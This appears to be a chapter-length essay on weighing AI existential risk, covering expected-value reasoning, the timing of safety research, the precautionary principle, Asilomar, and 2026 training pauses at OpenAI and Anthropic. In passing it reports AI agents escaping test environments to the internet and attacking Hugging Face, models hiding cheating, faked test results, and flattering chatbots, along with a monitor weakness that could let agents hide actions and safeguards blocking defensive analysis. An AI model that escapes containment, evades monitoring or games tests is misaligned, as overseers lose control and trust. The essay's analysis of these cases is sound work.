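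Narayanan and Kapoor make this case more fully in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a probability can come from the frequency of similar past events, from a well-tested theory, or from somebody's judgement. For human extinction caused by AI, there are no similar events and no such theory, which leaves only judgement. They think a government should give people a better reason than somebody's judgement for restricting what they may do.

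People also drop the conditions on an estimate when they repeat it. Hubinger gave his estimate for "the next decade", and the body of the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports it that way. But the summary at the top says "this decade", which would end about six years sooner, and attributes the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" rather than to him alone.

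The usual reply is that decisions imply a probability whether or not anyone states it. Suppose a company can spend $1 million on isolating its test network to prevent a break-in that would cost $50 million. Assuming that isolation would certainly work and only cost matters, the company should pay if it thinks the chance of a break-in is above 2 per cent. A manager who says the chance is unknowable still has to decide whether to pay, and that decision treats the chance as either above or below 2 per cent.

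People who avoid numbers still make a judgement, but they express it in words. A Bloomberg article that Insider.gr published in Greek in September 2026 says the best answer to whether AI will kill us all is that nobody knows. Its second-best answer is that AI probably won't, but the odds are still worrying. Readers can take "worrying" to mean almost anything. Morgan reported that the lowest probability advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency associated with the word "likely" varied between them by a factor of about 10,000.

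The reply is right that a choice implies something about the company's estimate, but the choice shows only which side of 2 per cent that estimate lies on. The company would make the same choice at 7.4 per cent as at 25.2. A reader who commented on Hanania's article argued similarly that a 2 per cent chance of extinction and a 17 per cent chance call for very similar policies. The choice of pooling rule therefore matters only when different rules give results on different sides of the threshold for acting.

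A more practical difficulty, raised by another reader, is that some optimistic forecasts surely assume governments will restrict AI. If officials then use the low risk estimates as a reason not to restrict it, they remove what made the estimates low. AI Impacts' question about extinction doesn't specify what governments will do, so we can't tell from the results how much of the optimism depends on expecting restrictions.

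Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions for this reason, such as how a forecast would change under different policies. They also advise governments to use forecasts as planning scenarios rather than precise estimates, and to agree in advance on what would make them reconsider. One of their examples is an AI system independently completing software projects that last several weeks, which officials can check for without first deciding which estimate of extinction risk to believe.

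## How should a problem that may never arise be weighed against the harm it could do?

The decision about isolating a test network depended on only one probability because the example assumed that isolation would work. But a team doing safety research can spend years on a danger and barely reduce it, so whoever funds the work also has to estimate how much it would help.

### The expected-value rule

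A common rule multiplies three quantities:

value of the work = *p* × *L* × *r*

Here *p* is the chance that the problem arises, *L* is the loss if it does, and *r* is the share of that loss the work would remove. The work is worth doing if its value is greater than its cost. These are invented figures for two problems, with losses and costs in the same units:

| | Speculative problem | Certain problem |
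|---|---|---|
| Chance that it arises, *p* | 3% | 100% |
| Loss if it does, *L* | 2,000 | 60 |
| Share of the loss removed, *r* | 2% | 4% |
| Value of the work | 1.2 | 2.4 |

If each project costs 1, both are worth paying for, but a funder who can afford only one should choose the certain problem. The two problems have the same expected loss, since 3 per cent of 2,000 is 60, so the certain problem is the better choice only because the work is twice as effective against it. If nothing else changes, the speculative problem becomes the better choice once *p* passes 6 per cent.

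The answer changes a great deal if the funder has misjudged *r* for the speculative problem:

| Share removed, *r* | Value when *p* is 3% | *p* at which it overtakes the certain problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.06 | Never, even at 100% |
| 1% | 0.6 | 12% |
| 2% | 1.2 | 6% |
| 4% | 2.4 | 3% |
| 10% | 6 | 1.2% |

A funder who knew *p* exactly could still choose the wrong project, though public arguments about AI are mostly about *p*. *r* is also harder to estimate, because it requires guessing what the problem will look like, whether a remedy that works on today's models will work on later ones, and whether a company would have fixed the problem anyway to sell its product. The work can also do harm, which makes *r* negative, as when OpenAI's penalties taught a model to hide its cheating.

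For failures that researchers can already measure, *r* is probably well above zero, because Anthropic's automated researchers reduced all ten failures they worked on. There is no comparable evidence for failures that nobody can measure yet.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks the chance that building AI leads to disaster depends heavily on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can look inside them, and whether they will hold a model back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that this chance is fixed, as in a roll of dice. In terms of the rule, he believes *r* is large. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and that he has to believe it because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. But thezvi agrees that safeguards solve most of the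 problems of today's systems. The two disagree about whether such care will be enough for much more capable systems, which can't be determined from today's results.

### Working now or later

Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars is a claim about *r*. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he accepts that Mars may one day be badly overcrowded and polluted, and that some AI may "turn evil" in hundreds or thousands of years. He ignores both dangers because he doesn't know how to work on them productively today. On this view, *p* may be above zero and *L* may be huge, but *r* is so small that working on these dangers now has almost no value.

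In 2014, the philosopher Toby Ord gave a fuller argument for waiting in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. He calls the main difficulty nearsightedness, because people see a distant danger less clearly than a close one. A researcher who starts decades early may choose the wrong danger or the wrong part of it. Other people might have done the work anyway, or done it more easily with tools that did not exist yet. Ord had no measurement of the difference, but he thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

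Events after 2016 give some support to both sides. Language models learned much of their common sense from text, so some of the earlier research on penalties for impact was probably aimed at the wrong systems. But in 2017 Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, in which people compared short clips of simulated robots and video games, and a program learned from their choices. Developers later used the same approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train chatbots, which its inventors had not been working on, although it also led chatbots to flatter users.

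Ord's essay gives several reasons to start early. One is that some research must happen in stages, like building a skyscraper storey by storey, so adding people at the last minute will not help. Ord was least sure about this reason, because the business examples he knew suggested a lead time of two years at most. He was more confident about the case for general preparation, such as finding out which dangers matter, training people and attracting others to the field. He thought an hour of early recruitment could produce a hundred hours of work later.

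Early study can also be cheap. Amodei and colleagues chose problems they considered "ready for experimentation today", and an experiment with a simulated robot costs very little compared with an accident in a power grid. The results can show whether a danger is credible, and Ord accepts this as a good reason to do some specific research early.

Safety work may also be useful even if the predicted harm never occurs. A method that stops a coding agent from faking its test results is useful to any company that uses the agent. Suppose the speculative project in the first table also brings an everyday benefit of 1.5. Its total value then rises from 1.2 to 2.7, and it ranks above the certain problem with *p* unchanged.

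Someone who waits also takes the risk that the problem arrives first. If *q* is the chance of that, work today is the better choice when

*r* today > (1 − *q*) × *r* later

If today's work is half as effective as later work, waiting is better unless *q* is above 50 per cent. If it is a tenth as effective, as Ord suggested, the threshold rises to 90 per cent. The calculation somewhat understates the case for starting early, because it assumes that the funder can pay for the work only once and that early results do not help later researchers.

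Calculating expected loss can explain why the researchers in AI Impacts' survey called Russell's problem important but did not rate work on it today as more valuable than other work. A researcher might give the problem a 10 per cent chance of arising and a loss of 2,000 if it does. The expected loss is then 200, more than three times that of the certain problem, so the researcher calls it important. If work today would remove only 0.2 per cent of that loss, its value is 0.4, well below the 2.4 for work on the certain problem. If the same work done in ten years would remove 2 per cent, its value would be 4. These answers are consistent, but nobody knows how many respondents reasoned this way.

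Ord's advice also depends on how soon advanced AI is expected. In 2014 he relied on a survey that put roughly human-level AI in 2040 or 2050, which left 25 to 35 years. The latest AI Impacts forecast for AI that can do every task is 2042, which is 16 years from now. By his own reasoning, researchers should now spend a larger share of their time on specific dangers and less on general preparation. Ord has since argued, in *Broad Timelines*, that nobody knows when AI will transform the world and that people can plan without being certain.

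### Tiny chances of enormous losses

The rule can give absurd results when *L* has no upper limit. Suppose someone warns of a disaster with a one in a billion chance and a loss of 1,000 trillion. With *r* at 2 per cent, work on preventing it is worth 20,000, over 8,000 times as much as the work on the certain problem. Anyone could win an argument about funding by imagining a bigger disaster. Philosophers call this reasoning Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him an enormous reward.

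The median answer from AI researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey was 10 per cent, so most of them aren't claiming that the chance is tiny. Governments and companies routinely prepare for less likely events. The objection does apply to people who think the chance is minute but say the stakes are so high that the low probability doesn't matter.

Ignoring every danger below some fixed probability also causes problems, because a planner can divide a single danger into many versions. If the cut-off is one in a million, a thousand versions could each fall below it and all be ignored. It is better to be cautious when estimating *r*. When somebody has just imagined a danger, there is no evidence that any particular action would help, and the action might just as easily make things worse. If the good and bad effects are equally likely and equally large, *r* is zero and the size of the loss no longer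 matters.

*L* can also depend on *p*. Some philosophers count everyone who might live in future as part of the loss from extinction, which makes it astronomically large. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that high estimates of risk tend to weaken this case for prevention. Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth 1, and the chance of extinction is the same in every century:

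| Chance of extinction per century | Expected value of the future | Gain from removing one percentage point of risk this century |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.05 |
| 2% | 49 | 0.5 |

Saving humanity this century is worth less in a more dangerous world, because something else will probably destroy humanity soon afterwards. This changes if the danger is high now but will fall sharply later, which is what "time of perils" means in Thorstad's title. Anyone who thinks AI risk is high and the loss would be astronomical therefore has to explain why later centuries would be so much safer.

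Some critics go too far in the other direction. In 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" because AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply, defends the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. This follows from multiplying *p* by *L*. To show that a danger deserves no attention, a critic has to argue that it is extremely unlikely or that nothing can be done about it, not just that it is hypothetical.

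### Attention to present harms

The *Nature* editorial also complained that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. In a 2017 article from Stanford Graduate School of Business, Ng similarly says that hype about evil AI is covering up the more serious issue of people losing their jobs.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tried to state this objection precisely. In their version, talk of extinction attracts investment to AI, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies steer public attention towards future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate on future systems. Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. They add that more investment could also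 pay for work on present harms.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the objection in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI might do.

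The frightening headlines made participants rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms, which they still rated as more likely than catastrophes.

One result in the second experiment did suggest distraction. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses at once, this result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*P* = 0.051, against a threshold of 0.05). In the third experiment, with 4,800 people, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that chance could easily produce. The drop in the second experiment may therefore have been chance too.

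However, the participants saw only five headlines and had no budget to divide. A person can worry about two things at once, but funders have limited money and parliaments have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about the experiments, which don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A better test would compare how research funders and legislators divided their money and time before and after warnings about extinction became common.

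Some work helps with both present harms and harms that may never arise. In 2025, the flattering version of GPT-4o encouraged users to act on impulse, and it was also the kind of oversight failure that people worry about in later systems. Where the two kinds of harm compete for money, the expected-value rule already includes present harms, with *p* at 100 per cent, and the certain problem ranked first in the first table.

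### The cost of false alarms

If people act on small probabilities, most of their precautions will turn out to have been unnecessary. Suppose a company faces 25 separate threats, each with a 4 per cent chance of causing a $50 million loss, and can prevent each one for $1 million. It should pay every time, because spending $25 million prevents one $50 million loss on average. But about 24 of the payments will look like mistakes afterwards. A false alarm therefore doesn't show that the warning was unreasonable.

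The people listening may not see it that way. Suppose they stop paying attention after ten warnings in a row have come to nothing. If each warning has a 4 per cent chance of coming true, there is about a two in three chance that the first ten will all come to nothing (0.96¹⁰), and nobody will then act on the eleventh. The harm counted for a false alarm should include this loss of trust, which the simple rule leaves out.

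OpenAI faced this criticism in 2019. It held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. Nine months later it released the model and reported that it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse. The worry was about misuse, not accidents, but people have cited the episode ever since as an example of exaggerated danger.

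Forecasters can limit the loss of trust when a predicted harm doesn't occur by giving a probability and saying in advance what would make them withdraw the warning. After a year without incident, "a 4 per cent chance this year" remains much more credible than "this could kill us all". Precautions taken without publicity also put less trust at risk than public predictions, since a company can isolate its test network without having to persuade the public that a break-in is coming.

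### Precaution, Collingridge and Asilomar

The precautionary principle lets people act before they agree on the numbers. Under the fairly modest version in the United Nations' Rio Declaration of 1992, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This version fits the expected-value rule well, because judging whether a measure is cost-effective requires some idea of *r*.

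Stronger versions of the precautionary principle forbid an activity until somebody has shown that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that such a rule would forbid everything, because precautions have risks too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) illustrates the harm of slow progress with his father's death from a disease that became curable a few years later. Safeguards can also hinder defence. According to Information Age, Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with tools from OpenAI and Anthropic, but the tools' safeguards blocked the work and the company had to use a Chinese model instead.

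In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive. Epic's first sepsis model is a small example, because hundreds of hospitals had already adopted it when the Michigan researchers published their results. Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse, so that they can correct mistakes as they learn.

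Biologists faced this dilemma in the 1970s, when they learned to combine DNA from different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals into bacteria that live in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Nobody knew whether this could happen. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments.

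In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide what to do next. They agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions that increased with the estimated danger. These included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and biological ones, such as weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They ruled out the most dangerous experiments for the time being. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued binding guidelines for the laboratories it funded. It relaxed them over the following years as evidence of safety accumulated.

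In a 2008 article in *Nature*, Berg wrote that, as far as anyone knew, no such experiment had harmed public health. That could mean that the precautions worked or that the danger had never been serious, and the lack of known harm doesn't show which. Either way, the pause was a small burden, since it lasted about seven months and gave scientists time to design safeguards that they could later loosen.

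Asilomar is a less useful model for AI than it looks. Berg's group could name the experiments it wanted to stop, but a new language model is a general tool whose dangerous uses may be unknown until after training. Most of the biologists worked in universities and depended on public grants, so a funding agency could enforce the rules. AI companies depend instead on investors and customers, and they compete with companies in other countries. Unlike bacteria in a laboratory, some of OpenAI's agents also searched for ways out of their test environments.

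### Precautions and pauses at the laboratories

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, requires extra safeguards for models rated "High" and more for those rated "Critical". In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High for biological and chemical risks, though it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it also rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for hacking as a precaution, according to the model's system card. These ratings mostly concern misuse, but OpenAI reversed the usual burden of proof by acting when it could not rule the danger out.

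In August, OpenAI again took precautions before it was sure they were needed. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that it had preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might be Critical for hacking. From 7 August, it required monitoring whenever anyone used Astra with tools. On 1 September, it announced that Astra was its first Critical model. Had OpenAI waited for a firm conclusion, Astra would have run with weaker monitoring for most of August.

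OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. This was only partly a precaution, because its agents had already attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI has said the pause did not stop all research. The company estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the monitored work.

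OpenAI's second pause in training began around 20 September, after the agent being trained had reached an outside chatbot. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

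This is unusually direct evidence about *r*, since the pause led to real escape routes being found and repaired, but it doesn't show that the repairs were sufficient. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but as of 22 October METR and Redwood Research had not verified this.

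Anthropic pledged in its original safety policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Competition reduces what one company can achieve alone. Suppose five companies create equal shares of a danger, and a pause would halve the share of any company that takes part. If one company pauses, *r*, the reduction in the total danger, is 10 per cent, and that company may lose customers to the other four. If all five pause, *r* is 50 per cent and none of them falls behind. A pause can therefore be worthwhile for all five together even if it isn't worthwhile for one company alone.

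"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from staff of AI companies, says that society "may need the option to buy time" and that the tools to slow the whole industry do not yet exist. Information Age, which quotes these passages, describes the letter as a plea to slow down, but the passages are more cautious than that. Creating the option to slow down would be much less disruptive than using it. Someone who thinks a pause would be a mistake today, or doubts that one will ever be needed, can still want governments to be able to arrange one.

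Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November, having put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei, its CEO, said that no incident or suspected incident had caused the delay, which makes it a clearer case of precaution than either of OpenAI's pauses. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

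Smaller research projects continue during the delay, which will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. It says it has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, although that total is little indication of how many were dangerous. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

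Amodei still opposes a general halt, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first (KTVU, *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as his essay, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people.

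Amodei's measures are easy to reverse, as Collingridge advised, which also makes them easy to abandon. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presents them as experiments, not permanent commitments. He wants laws to bind every leading developer, since one company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. One such law would bar companies from using a much more capable new model to develop its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors.
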